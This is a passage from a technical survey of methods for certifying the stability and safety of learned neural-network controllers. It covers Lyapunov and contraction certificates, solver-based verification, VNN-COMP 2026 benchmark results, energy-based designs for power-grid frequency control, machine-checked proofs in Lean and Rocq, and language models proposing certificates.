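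Dai and colleagues compared two training methods. One trains on a growing list of counterexamples, and the other uses the solver to find the worst violation in the whole region and then reduces it directly. For a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, the first method did not finish within five days, while the second succeeded in 65.7 hours on average. Dai and colleagues suspect that each round of training with the first method fixed the listed states and created large violations elsewhere. On a pendulum, where a few samples cover the state space well, the first method took 8.4 seconds and the second took 224.

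Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even when the controller has a single neuron. Therefore, no verifier can be fast on every problem unless P = NP. Practical methods differ in which functions they accept and how they divide up the region.

### Satisfiability solvers

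To prove that V is positive and falls throughout a box of states, the engineer gives a satisfiability solver for real numbers the negation, that V is not positive or does not fall at some state in the box. The solver dReal uses interval arithmetic to compute a range that contains every value of the expression over the box. If the range rules out a violation, dReal has cleared the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each piece, until it has cleared every piece or reached one smaller than a set tolerance.

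If the solver rules out every counterexample, the conditions are proved, but a violation it reports may be a false alarm because the computed range can be wider than the true one. The 2026 iron-ball method therefore samples states around the reported piece and keeps only those that violate the conditions.

The loop x⁺ = 0.9x with V = |x| shows why such solvers can be slow. V falls by 0.1|x| at every step, but interval arithmetic bounds the two terms of V(x⁺) − V(x) separately. On an interval from a to b, with 0 < a < b, V(x⁺) is at most 0.9b and V(x) is at least a, so the check succeeds only if 0.9b < a. Since b can therefore exceed a by only about 11 per cent, covering the states from 0.01 to 1 takes 44 intervals. With six state variables, a grid with 44 divisions along each axis would have about seven billion cells.

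Satisfiability solvers such as dReal accept almost any formula, including sines and the smooth activation function tanh. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used dReal in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), an early system that trained a controller and a neural V together. According to Dai and colleagues, its controllers were linear and the machines they controlled were simple. Yang and colleagues report that it ran into errors beyond two state variables. These limits are specific to the 2019 system, since the 2026 iron-ball method also uses dReal but with neural controllers and three state variables.

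### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU network exactly, because the network is piecewise linear. Suppose a unit's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output w = max(0, y) is the only number that satisfies

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ y,  w ≤ uβ,  w ≤ y − l(1 − β),

where β must be 0 or 1. If β = 1, the second and fourth conditions force w = y. If β = 0, the first and third force w = 0. The solver needs one such switch for every unit whose sign can change within the box.

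Dai and colleagues wrote the controller, V and the machine's dynamics as networks of this type, using a variant that also lets a fraction of negative inputs through. The solver then maximises

V(x⁺) − V(x) + κV(x)

over a box around the equilibrium. If the maximum is zero, attained at the equilibrium, V meets the decrease condition everywhere in the box. If it is positive, the solver returns the state with the largest violation. The number of possible settings doubles with every switch, although the solver can usually discard most of them in groups.

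A verified box is not itself a region of attraction, so Dai and colleagues used a further mixed-integer program to find the lowest value of V on the box's boundary and took the sublevel set below that value as their estimate. Yang and colleagues object that this set is not guaranteed to be forward invariant. In discrete time, a single step can jump across the boundary to a state outside the box where V is low but the solver has not checked that V keeps decreasing.

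The verified region can be much smaller than the set of states from which the controller actually stabilizes the system. In simulations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with 10,000 starting states drawn from a box somewhat larger than the verified one, the neural controller brought 9,996 to a hover, while a standard linear controller managed 8,078.

Because the method is restricted to piecewise linear functions, most machines first need an approximate model. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the Lyapunov function V always fell under the network model but sometimes rose under the original equations. The proof therefore covers only the model, although the simulated quadrotor still reached its target.

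Mixed-integer programs can also verify a network without searching for a new Lyapunov function. Detailleur and colleagues mention methods that compare the network with an existing optimisation-based robust controller. If the network's commands never differ from the robust controller's by more than that controller can tolerate, its stability guarantee also applies to the network.

### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

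Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. For an input y between l < 0 and u > 0,

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If y cannot change sign, the unit is already linear and needs no approximation. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a linear function of the state that bounds the network's output, and its extreme values on a box lie at the corners. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. If the result is still too loose, it splits the box or fixes the signs of individual units, and processes many of the resulting cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

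In the example x⁺ = 0.9x, V = |x| can be written as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). On the interval from −1 to 1, the inputs to both units can change sign, and the bound fails. One cut at zero makes both units linear on each side. The computed change in V is then exactly −0.1|x|, so two pieces cover every state, including the origin. Interval arithmetic needed 44 pieces to cover just the states from 0.01 to 1 on one side. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium.

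They also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box B and then looked for a sublevel set inside it. This demands a decrease even at states from which the controller may be unable to recover. Yang and colleagues instead choose a level ρ and require that every state x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x⁺ is also in B;
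- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The states in B with V < ρ then form a forward invariant set in which every trajectory converges. The first condition keeps the next state in B, and V stays below ρ because it decreases. The set can extend to the boundary of B. In two dimensions, with x⁺ = 0.9x, V = |x|² and a square B of side 2, the new condition certifies the whole square, which is 27 per cent larger in area than the inscribed circle found by the old method. The method uses bisection to find the largest ρ that passes verification.

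The change was decisive for the planar quadrotor because, under the old requirement, the quick search kept finding counterexamples throughout training, so no candidate was worth verifying.

Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that work without measuring the full state. A second network, an observer, estimates the missing variables, and the estimation errors become extra state variables of the closed loop. One of these controllers steers a quadrotor at constant height using six distance readings. Another balances a pendulum while measuring only its angle, with a motor limited to a third of the largest torque gravity can exert. Earlier neural controllers could use more than eight times gravity's maximum torque.

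| Work | System | State variables | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | Training and checking, small region |
| Dai and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 min | Training and checking, small region |
| Dai and colleagues | Full quadrotor | 12 | 65.7 h | Training and checking, small region |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | Final check |
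| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | Final check |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | Final check |
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor, distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | Final check |

The 2021 times are out of date, and they can't be compared directly with the 2024 times because the regions, models and hardware differ. Dai and colleagues also needed about a day for a larger quadrotor region, and their 16-minute average leaves out two runs that exceeded six hours. A fairer comparison uses the same trained networks. On networks from a 2023 method based on mixed-integer programming, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart balancing a pole, and 217 instead of 1,935 for a simplified aircraft with six state variables.

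A solver checks only the states and inequalities that the engineer submits to it, so a proof can be wrong if the code skips some of them. In the aircraft example, Yang and colleagues found that the 2023 verification code had skipped parts of the box. After its developers corrected the code, the method no longer succeeded on the aircraft.

Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can find V without a training loop. Detailleur and colleagues start with a fixed controller. They describe each ReLU output w for input y by the exact conditions w ≥ 0, w ≥ y and w(w − y) = 0, and the machine by polynomial equations. The optimiser then searches a chosen family of functions for a V that falls whenever these conditions hold, so it finds V and proves the inequality in one step. Polynomials can enclose tanh but cannot describe it exactly, so the optimiser must also allow for motions that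 the real loop never makes, and may fail to prove that a stable controller is stable.

### The gap at the origin

Every strict Lyapunov function stops decreasing at the equilibrium and decreases only slightly near it, so a solver has to distinguish a tiny negative number from zero there. In the interval calculation for x⁺ = 0.9x, the intervals shrink in proportion to their distance from the origin, so reaching it would take infinitely many.

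Smooth networks often have a real violation near the origin as well. Subtracting N(0) from the output of a network N makes V zero at the origin but does not make its gradient zero there. Suppose ẋ = −x and training produces V = x² + 0.001x. V is negative for x between −0.001 and 0, and it rises along trajectories between −0.0005 and 0. Both Lyapunov conditions hold for |x| ≥ 0.01, but a solver cannot prove them near the origin, however long it runs, because they are false there.

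*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* excludes a small region around the origin from the solver's check. The system is an iron ball hanging below an electromagnet, and its state consists of the coil's magnetic flux, the air gap and the ball's momentum. Each variable is scaled to run from −1 to 1, which for the air gap means 1.5 millimetres either side of the 7-millimetre target. The excluded region has radius σ = 0.04, which corresponds to 0.06 millimetres of air gap. The solver, dReal, proved that the Lyapunov function V is positive and decreases along trajectories everywhere else in the scaled box.

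Inside the excluded ball, a linear approximation takes over. Write the closed loop as

ż = Az + g(z),

where A is the matrix of first derivatives at the origin and g contains the higher-order terms. All the eigenvalues of A have real parts of about −7.48 or below, so the linear part is stable. A semidefinite program supplies a positive definite matrix P for which Q = −(AᵀP + PA) is also positive definite. The second derivatives of the closed loop limit g to a multiple of |z|², so the local function V₀ = zᵀPz satisfies

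V̇₀ ≤ −(q − K|z|)|z|²,

where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q and K depends on P and the bounds on the second derivatives. V₀ falls whenever 0 < |z| < r, with r = q/K.

The two proofs also have to overlap. A trajectory that enters the excluded ball could leave it again before V₀ takes control. To prevent this, the ball must fit inside a sublevel set of V₀ that itself fits within radius r. With p₁ and p₂ as the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, this holds if

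σ < r√(p₁/p₂).

For the iron ball, the right-hand side is 0.0617, which is larger than 0.04, so the test passes. In the paper's other example, a controller for the chaotic Lorenz equations, the radius is 0.1 and the limit is 0.83.

One step of this calculation is not proved. The method estimates the largest second derivatives from a dense sample of states within radius 0.04, but then uses the estimate out to radius r, which is at least 0.0617. The test would still pass if the true K were up to 54 per cent larger than the estimate. An interval bound on the second derivatives over the larger ball would show rigorously whether the test passes.

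Without the linear step, the solver's result still proves safety and an approximate return to the target. Let m be the largest value of V in the excluded ball, and suppose that the sublevel set V ≤ m lies inside the verified region. V decreases along trajectories outside the ball, so every trajectory from a verified sublevel set reaches the ball in finite time. If it leaves again, V is at most m as it exits and then decreases, so the state remains in V ≤ m forever. The result does not rule out a small permanent oscillation or a second equilibrium a fraction of a millimetre from the target.

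The guaranteed return time can be very long. In the iron-ball example, V falls at a rate of at least 0.01|z|² outside the excluded ball, and so by at least 0.000016 per second. A state that starts in the plotted sublevel set V ≤ 2.06 is therefore guaranteed to reach the excluded ball within about 129,000 seconds, or 36 hours. Judging from the eigenvalues, the real motion near the target settles within about a second.

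Piecewise linear networks can avoid the gap. Their V has a kink at the equilibrium, like |x|, so V and its decrease both shrink in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium. If the inequality holds on a small piece next to the equilibrium, where everything is linear, it holds all the way to the equilibrium. Dai and colleagues could therefore include the equilibrium in their box, subject to the solver's numerical tolerance.

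### The Lyapunov benchmark in 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results from July 2026. One benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a neural controller for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. The controller and its Lyapunov function V come from CT-BaB, which succeeds the 2024 method and brings branch-and-bound into training. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations. In each of the 80 tasks, the verifier must determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold on a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

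Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 80 tasks, proving 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12. The time limits for the whole benchmark add up to 0.6 hours, an average limit of 27 seconds per task. α,β-CROWN also won the competition overall. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. No other tool proved any of the 68, but NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight.

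The best tools now check rings of this size in seconds, but general-purpose verifiers still vary enormously in how well they handle Lyapunov conditions. The 68 proofs do not establish that the quadrotor is stable, because the random rings may not cover the whole sublevel set and the proofs use a neural network approximation of the quadrotor's dynamics.

A related benchmark, cersyve, tests safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must show that the certified set respects the safety constraints and is forward invariant. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. The benchmark covers the first of the three claims about a learned controller, that it stays in a safe set, but does not test convergence.

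A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, and the competition's organisers now test each one against the exact input limits. They have no comparable check for a claim that no counterexample exists. Across the regular events, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The two successful tools agreed on every task in the Lyapunov benchmark, which is reassuring, though both rely on similar bounding techniques. Ladner and colleagues want solvers to eventually output proofs that other software can check. Rounding is also a concern because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the controller runs in finite precision.

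### Contraction certificates

A contraction certificate compares trajectories with each other instead of with an equilibrium. Let J(x) be the matrix of first derivatives of the closed loop ẋ = F(x), and suppose that a positive definite matrix P and a number λ > 0 satisfy

J(x)ᵀP + PJ(x) ≤ −2λP

at every state in a convex, forward invariant region. The difference η between two trajectories obeys η̇ = J̄η, where J̄ is the average of J along the straight line between them. Therefore

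d/dt (ηᵀPη) ≤ −2λ ηᵀPη,

and the distance between the trajectories, measured with P, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). If the region contains an equilibrium, every trajectory in it converges there. The engineer does not need to know where the equilibrium is. The argument also works when F changes with time, so it suits machines that follow a moving command.

The contraction inequality stays strict at the equilibrium, so the solver doesn't have to exclude a ball around it. However, the inequality constrains a whole matrix at every state, which can be more restrictive than a Lyapunov condition. For Tedrake's system ẋ = −x + x³, the Jacobian J = −1 + 3x² is negative only for |x| < 0.577, whereas the Lyapunov function x²/2 proves convergence for |x| < 1. A matrix P that varies with the state can enlarge the contraction region, but the solver then has to check a more complicated inequality.

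The iron-ball paper compares its method with an earlier contraction method that also works from data. If its contraction condition holds everywhere, the earlier method can prove convergence from every starting state, which interval solvers cannot do because they need a bounded region. However, the earlier method requires that a controller could stabilise the linear part of the model on its own.

### Finite-horizon reachability

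Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states forward in time. At each step, the tool computes a set that contains every command the network could output, then a set that contains every state that could follow. If none of these sets of states touches the unsafe region before time T, the closed loop is safe until T from every starting state. CORA and NNV, which both entered the 2026 competition, can analyse closed loops this way, for example to show that a car keeps a safe distance for a given period.

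The method needs no V, and the machine need not have an equilibrium. But the enclosures can grow even when the true set shrinks. This happens for x⁺ = x + 0.1u with the controller u = −x if a tool stores only separate intervals for x and u. The intervals don't record the link between x and u, so the computed width grows by 10 per cent per step. After 50 steps the computed set is 117 times as wide as at the start, while the true set has shrunk to half a per cent of its original width. CORA and NNV avoid this error by using shapes called zonotopes and star sets, which keep track of linear relations between variables. Nonlinear terms still add some width at each step.

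A proof of safety up to time T does not cover later times. If the dynamics do not change over time and the set reached at time T lies inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from T, so the loop is safe forever. This does not prove convergence, since the state could keep circulating inside the set. But if the set reached at time T lies inside a region of attraction certified by a Lyapunov function, every trajectory is safe until T and then converges to the target.

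## 2017–2026: LaSalle's principle applied to learned controllers, by hand and by computer

A search for a Lyapunov function V for a trained network may find nothing. Engineers can instead choose a known function first, usually the machine's energy, and restrict the network so that this function never increases, whatever weights training produces. Training then affects the controller's performance but cannot make the loop unstable. Parks and others also chose the function first when they designed adaptive controllers in the 1960s. Energy is usually only a weak Lyapunov function, so proving convergence requires either LaSalle's invariance principle or an extra term that makes the function strict.

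### A brake that cannot add energy

Give the damped pendulum a learned brake, u = −n(ω), where n is a neural network that reads only the angular velocity:

θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = −sin θ − bω − n(ω).

The energy now changes at the rate

V̇ = −bω² − ωn(ω).

If n(ω) always has the same sign as ω, the energy never rises. The invariance step is the same as for the damped pendulum, because the brake applies no torque when ω is zero. This one-page algebraic proof therefore holds for every Lipschitz continuous network with this sign property, and it doesn't require checking the trained weights with a solver.

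An increasing function that passes through the origin has the required sign. To build one from ReLUs, take for positive ω

n(ω) = Σ qⱼ max(0, ω − bⱼ),  0 = b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ …

Each unit switches on at its own threshold, so the slope after the l-th threshold is q₁ + … + q_l. The designer sets q₁ = μ₁² and q_l = μ_l² − μ_(l−1)², which makes this slope equal to μ_l². Gradient descent can then change each μ_l freely without making the slope negative. A mirror-image sum covers negative ω.

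### Frequency control in a power grid

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) uses such networks to steady a power grid's frequency. When consumption exceeds production, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can change their power output almost at will, so a learned rule can set how strongly each one reacts. Each controller uses only the frequency measured at its own location.

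Let δᵢ be the rotor angle of generator i relative to the average and ωᵢ its deviation from the nominal frequency. Then

Mᵢω̇ᵢ = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(δᵢ − δⱼ),

where Mᵢ is inertia, pᵢ the net power fed in, Dᵢ the natural damping and Bᵢⱼ the strength of the line between i and j. This is a network of coupled pendulums. A single generator tied to a very large grid, with p = 0 and M = B = 1, obeys exactly the equations of the pendulum with a learned brake.

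If total production and consumption do not match, the grid settles at a nonzero common frequency deviation ω*. The energy argument then requires (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)) ≥ 0, but ω* is not known in advance. A nondecreasing uᵢ satisfies this inequality for every ω*, while it is not enough for uᵢ(ωᵢ) to have the same sign as ωᵢ.

Cui and colleagues prove convergence without the invariance principle. Their Lyapunov function V includes a cross-term between the line flows and the frequencies, multiplied by a small ε. This term is the counterpart of the ω sin θ term that made the pendulum's energy strict. With it, V̇ ≤ −cV for some c > 0, so convergence is exponential.

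One step of that proof is wrong as written, though it can be repaired. It takes the learned controller's contribution to V̇ to be harmless once ε is small enough. For the single generator this would require

(ω + ε sin δ)u(ω) ≥ 0,

which fails for every ε > 0 when ω lies between −ε sin δ and 0 and u(ω) is not zero. The other terms in V̇ can absorb the violation if the slope of u is bounded. Write b = D + u(ω)/ω for the effective damping. The earlier condition ε < b/(1 + b²/4) must now hold for every value that b takes, and ε = ½ satisfies it for all b between 0.6 and 7.4. A steeper network needs a smaller ε. Every ReLU network with finite weights has a bounded slope, so the conclusion survives for each trained controller, but the guaranteed rate depends on how steep the network is.

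The theorem's region of attraction is also too large. It includes every state in which connected generators are less than 90 degrees apart, at any speed. V falls there, but the state can leave the region. A generator that starts at δ = 0 with a high enough speed turns past 180 degrees and slips a full cycle. The safe estimate is again a sublevel set within the 90-degree limits, which for the single generator means an energy below 1.

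Cui and colleagues compared their monotone controller with an unconstrained network on a simulated New England grid with ten generators. Both networks' training losses converged, but only the monotone controller steadied the grid, while the unconstrained one produced large, unstable oscillations. Each training run covered only two simulated seconds, so a small, slowly growing oscillation may add little to the loss. The comparison concerns only one grid, but it shows that a low training loss does not prove that a controller is stable.

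Even with this restriction, the controller's average cost was 11.39 per cent lower than that of the best linear controller. Monotone networks can approximate any bounded, Lipschitz continuous, increasing response through the origin, so the restriction rules out only responses that sometimes weaken as the deviation grows. The simulations used a more detailed generator model than the proof did, which suggests, but does not prove, that the result tolerates some model mismatch.

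### Removing the steady frequency error

A controller that reacts only to the current frequency stops the drop but leaves the grid at ω*, away from its nominal value. To restore the nominal frequency, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, gave each controller a variable sᵢ that accumulates the frequency error, and trained an increasing network uᵢ(sᵢ) to map sᵢ to power.

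The proof is easiest to follow if all generators swing together as one. In simple units,

ω̇ = −Dω + p + u(s),  ṡ = −ω.

At equilibrium ω = 0 and u(s*) = −p, so the controller supplies exactly the missing power. Take

W = ω²/2 + ∫ (u(σ) − u(s*)) dσ,

with the integral running from s* to s. Because u is strictly increasing, the integral is positive everywhere except at s*. Differentiating gives

Ẇ = ω(−Dω + p + u(s)) − ω(u(s) − u(s*)) = −Dω².

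The network no longer appears in Ẇ. It acts as a spring, storing energy without creating any, and its shape can be freely set by training. W is a weak Lyapunov function, since Ẇ vanishes whenever ω = 0. If ω stays at zero, then u(s) = −p, and strict monotonicity leaves only s = s*. For the full grid, Jiang and colleagues use the invariance principle in the same way. Their controllers also exchange their marginal costs, the cost of one more unit of power, and differences in these costs add another term to Ẇ that is never positive. All these terms can stay at zero only in the state with nominal frequency and equal marginal costs, where the load is also shared at the lowest cost.

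This proof gives no convergence rate. With D = 1, the loop settles like e^(−t/2) if the network's slope near s* is 1 and like e^(−0.001t) if the slope is 0.001, and the theorem covers both cases. The theorem doesn't cover an inverter that has reached its power limit, because it requires a strictly increasing response and the response at the limit is flat. If the limit is below the missing power, no equilibrium exists and s grows forever. The stated region of attraction has the same gap as in the 2020 paper.

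In simulation, the learned controller restored the nominal frequency after a sudden rise in consumption at three places in the New England grid, and the frequency initially dipped less than without added control. The paper has no comparison with unconstrained reinforcement learning.

### Controllers that read positions

A brake needs to know the velocity, but many machines measure only position. Shi, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Negative Imaginary Neural ODEs*, designed controllers for machines whose motors push at the same points where the sensors measure. The name refers to the sign of the imaginary part of a linear system's frequency response. In one dimension, with a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness η, the linear version is

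q̈ = −ηq + cx,  ẋ = −r(γ²x − cq).

The controller's state x follows the position q with a delay, and the force cx pushes outward, in the direction of the displacement. Because the push arrives late, part of it opposes the motion and removes energy.

The total energy, including the controller's own, is

W = q̇²/2 + ηq²/2 + γ²x²/2 − cqx.

It is positive away from the origin when c² < ηγ², and

Ẇ = −r(γ²x − cq)².

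The proof does not require friction in the machine. Suppose Ẇ stays at zero. Then γ²x = cq, so ẋ = 0 and x is constant. If c is not zero, q is also constant and the mass is at rest. The forces on it must then balance, so ηq = cx = c²q/γ², and the condition on c allows this only if q = 0. Convergence follows from the invariance principle.

In the learned version, neural networks replace the quadratic energy γ²x²/2, the output cx and the coefficient r. Shi and colleagues use networks with built-in limits on how much they can stretch or shrink distances. Let γ now be the least factor by which the network inside the energy term stretches distances, and μ the largest slope of the output network. If the machine's spring energy is at least η|q|²/2 and meets a matching lower limit on its slope, the design condition is

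μ < γ√η.

The invariance step uses the same argument. When Ẇ stays at zero, the controller's state is at rest. The output network has a minimum slope above zero, so any change in position would change its output, and the machine must be at rest as well. The two force balances then give γ²|x| ≤ μ|q| and η|q| ≤ μ|x|. If x and q are not both zero, multiplying these inequalities gives ηγ² ≤ μ², which contradicts the design condition.

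A weakly coupled controller can satisfy the conditions of this proof but damp the oscillation very slowly. With η = γ = r = 1 and c = 0.01, the oscillation decays at a rate of about c²/4, so it takes about 40,000 time units to shrink by a factor of e.

Shi and colleagues also let the controller's internal coefficients depend on further sensor data, such as a camera image z(t). If z changes independently of the state, the closed loop's law of motion changes over time, so LaSalle's classical principle does not apply and its conclusion can fail. For example, if r falls like e^(−t), it is always positive, but the controller freezes and the mass keeps oscillating. If z stays within a bounded range and the networks are continuous, r stays above a positive constant, and a limiting argument like the one used for springs with bounded damping shows that the conclusion still holds.

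In a simulation of three masses on nonlinear springs without friction, the new constrained controller brought the masses to their resting positions, while a standard recurrent network trained on the same loss only held them nearby. The constrained controller also reached a lower final loss than both the recurrent network and a linear controller of the same family, for all six sizes of starting displacement. Here too the constraint did not reduce performance, although the test included no disturbances.

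### Why keep the weak function

The converse theorems guarantee a smooth strict Lyapunov function whenever the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The invariance principle might therefore be dispensable, and the cross-term of Cui and colleagues seems to support this.

The one-generator version of the integral controller can test the objection. Write g(s) = u(s) − u(s*) and subtract εωg(s) from W. The derivative becomes

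−(D − εg′)ω² + εDωg − εg²,

where g′ is the slope of the network. This is negative away from the equilibrium if

ε < D/(g′ + D²/4)

at every s. A strict function therefore exists and is easy to write down, but choosing ε requires an upper bound on the network's slope, and the rate it proves also depends on a lower bound. Before training, neither number is known. The invariance principle needs only the fact that u increases, so it can certify the whole family of networks in advance. After training, when the slopes are known, the engineer can compute ε and obtain the rate and the margin against disturbances that the weak function does not provide.

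The two methods complement each other for this loop. In general, the converse theorems do not supply the cross-term, but an engineer who cannot find one can still prove convergence from the energy.

### Letting a solver carry out the invariance step

In all these proofs a person worked out what must be true if V̇ stays at zero. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, turned that step into a question for a solver. One of their examples is a mass on a cubic spring with cubic friction:

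ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₁³ − x₂³,  V = x₁⁴ + 2x₂².

Here V̇ = −4x₂⁴, which is zero whenever the mass is momentarily still. If V̇ stayed at zero along a trajectory, all its time derivatives would be zero as well. The solver can compute these derivatives from the equations of motion without solving them. The second derivative of V is

V̈ = 16x₂³(x₁³ + x₂³),

which also vanishes when x₂ = 0, and so do the third and fourth. The fifth does not. A mass released from rest at x₁ has velocity x₂ ≈ −x₁³t a moment later, so V̇ ≈ −4x₁¹²t⁴, and the fifth derivative of V at the start is −96x₁¹². It is zero only at x₁ = 0.

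The general condition is that the first r derivatives of V along trajectories have no common zero except the origin. If this holds, V̇ ≤ 0 everywhere, and V is positive and grows without bound, then every trajectory converges to the origin. The condition is a nonlinear version of the rank test for observability, with repeated differentiation in place of the rows C, CA, CA² and so on. To check it, the solver searches for a nonzero state where all r derivatives vanish. For polynomial systems, the set of common zeros can shrink only finitely many times as r grows, leaving the states from which V̇ stays at zero. So if the origin is the only invariant set where V̇ = 0, some finite r proves it, although nobody knows in advance how large r must be.

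The same example shows why ordinary training struggles to produce a weak function. Suppose the learner tries V = c₀x₁⁴ + c₁x₂². Then

V̇ = (4c₀ − 2c₁)x₁³x₂ − 2c₁x₂⁴,

and V̇ ≤ 0 holds everywhere only if c₁ is exactly 2c₀. With c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 2.001, V̇ is already positive at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.05. Sampled states and gradient steps can bring the ratio close to 2 but will hardly ever hit it. Liu and Fitzsimmons therefore use algebra first. A polynomial that is never positive cannot have an odd power as its highest power of any variable, so the term x₁³x₂ must vanish, which fixes c₁ = 2c₀ before any numerical search begins.

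With both steps in place, three search methods found a valid function for this system in 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. They also found one for each of two similar systems with two state variables, in under two seconds each. The searches that required a strict function failed on all three systems.

A strict function does exist for the cubic spring, at least locally. Add 0.1x₁⁵x₂ to V and call the sum W. For |x₁| and |x₂| below 1,

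Ẇ ≤ −4x₂⁴ + 0.6x₁⁴x₂² − 0.1x₁⁸,

which is negative away from the origin. It also implies Ẇ ≤ −0.045W², so W is at most about 22/t from any start with W below 0.99. The displacement then shrinks like t^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as long. The invariance proof gives no hint of such slow convergence.

The method has not yet been applied to neural controllers. Liu and Fitzsimmons searched for stability proofs for ten systems, none of which contains a network. Their solver, Z3, handles polynomials well but not activation functions such as tanh, and a ReLU network has kinks where the higher derivatives do not exist. For now, a solver can do the invariance step when the closed loop is polynomial, but people still do it by hand for the structured networks above.

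### Proofs checked line by line

A solver decides one inequality at a time, so someone must still prove that the inequalities imply stability. The errors in the power-grid proof show that published arguments can go wrong at this step. People can write the whole proof as code in a proof assistant, a program with a small core, called the kernel, that checks every step. The best-known proof assistants are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

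Cohen and Rouhling proved LaSalle's invariance principle in Coq in 2017, and Rouhling used it a year later to verify a controller that swings up an inverted pendulum. Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* that Coq had no suitable library on differential equations at the time. The 2017 proof therefore assumed that each starting state has exactly one trajectory and that trajectories depend continuously on where they start.

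Affeldt and colleagues have now proved both facts in Rocq and removed these hypotheses for a real application. A humanoid robot must know which way is up to avoid falling, and an estimator computes this tilt from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a velocity measurement. The estimation error has two parts, z₁ and z₂, each a vector in three dimensions, and the function

V = |z₁|²/(2α) + |z₂|²/(2γ),

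with α and γ the estimator's gains, satisfies

V̇ ≤ −(|z₁|² − |z₁|h + h²),

where h is the size of the horizontal part of z₂. The bracket is zero only if z₁ = 0 and z₂ is vertical. Since the estimated direction always has length one, this leaves two states: no error, and an estimate that is exactly upside down.

Under the Rocq theorem, every physically possible trajectory converges to one of these two states. A published pen-and-paper analysis also proves that almost all of them converge to zero error, but the computer-checked proof does not include that result. The theorem still implies convergence to the correct tilt from any start where V is below 2/γ, because V equals 2/γ at the upside-down estimate and never rises. The estimator is not learned, and the proof covers its equations, not the program on the robot or the calibration of its sensors.

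Lean has a larger mathematical library, mathlib, but it does not yet contain a theorem that solutions of a differential equation exist for all future time. In *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, Doll and Shames (2026) prove Lyapunov's stability theorem for single points and whole sets, in continuous or discrete time. The proof does not use continuity of the motion, so it also applies to systems that jump. Their library includes LaSalle's principle, proved with the same argument as Cohen and Rouhling's. Their general theorems take a solution map as given, and they say that a complete proof of stability for an equilibrium of a differential equation is not yet possible.

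The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what the engineer intended. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) give a small example in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so a familiar-looking formula may behave unexpectedly when a signal vanishes, and whoever writes it has to state the missing condition. Writing a standard textbook lemma on noise filters in Lean also exposed an omission. The original proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum, which is allowed with probability one but not for every noise sequence.

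As Mejari and colleagues point out, it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof once the kernel has checked it. The reader has to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem. It is therefore acceptable to have a language model write the proof, even though it may produce a fluent but false argument.

### Certificates written by language models

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use language models to propose certificates and to prove them. For a given system, a model proposes a formula for V or for a barrier function, together with a control law if the system needs one. The software turns the proposal into a list of inequalities and tests them on sampled states. Inequalities that pass go to satisfiability solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds each. If the solvers are inconclusive, a second agent tries to write a Lean proof and uses the error messages to correct it. This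 agent can write only the body of the proof, not change the theorem, and an audit rejects placeholders and extra axioms. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the first model, which makes a new proposal.

One example has two state variables and a cosine in its equations. The model proposed the unit disc as the safe set and a control law with each command between −1 and 1. Solvers quickly proved three of the four conditions. The fourth, that the state always moves inward on the unit circle, contains the cosine, and the only applicable solver ran out of time. The agent proved this condition in Lean on its third attempt by showing that 1 − x₁² − x₂² increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The proof uses inequalities that a student could check by hand.

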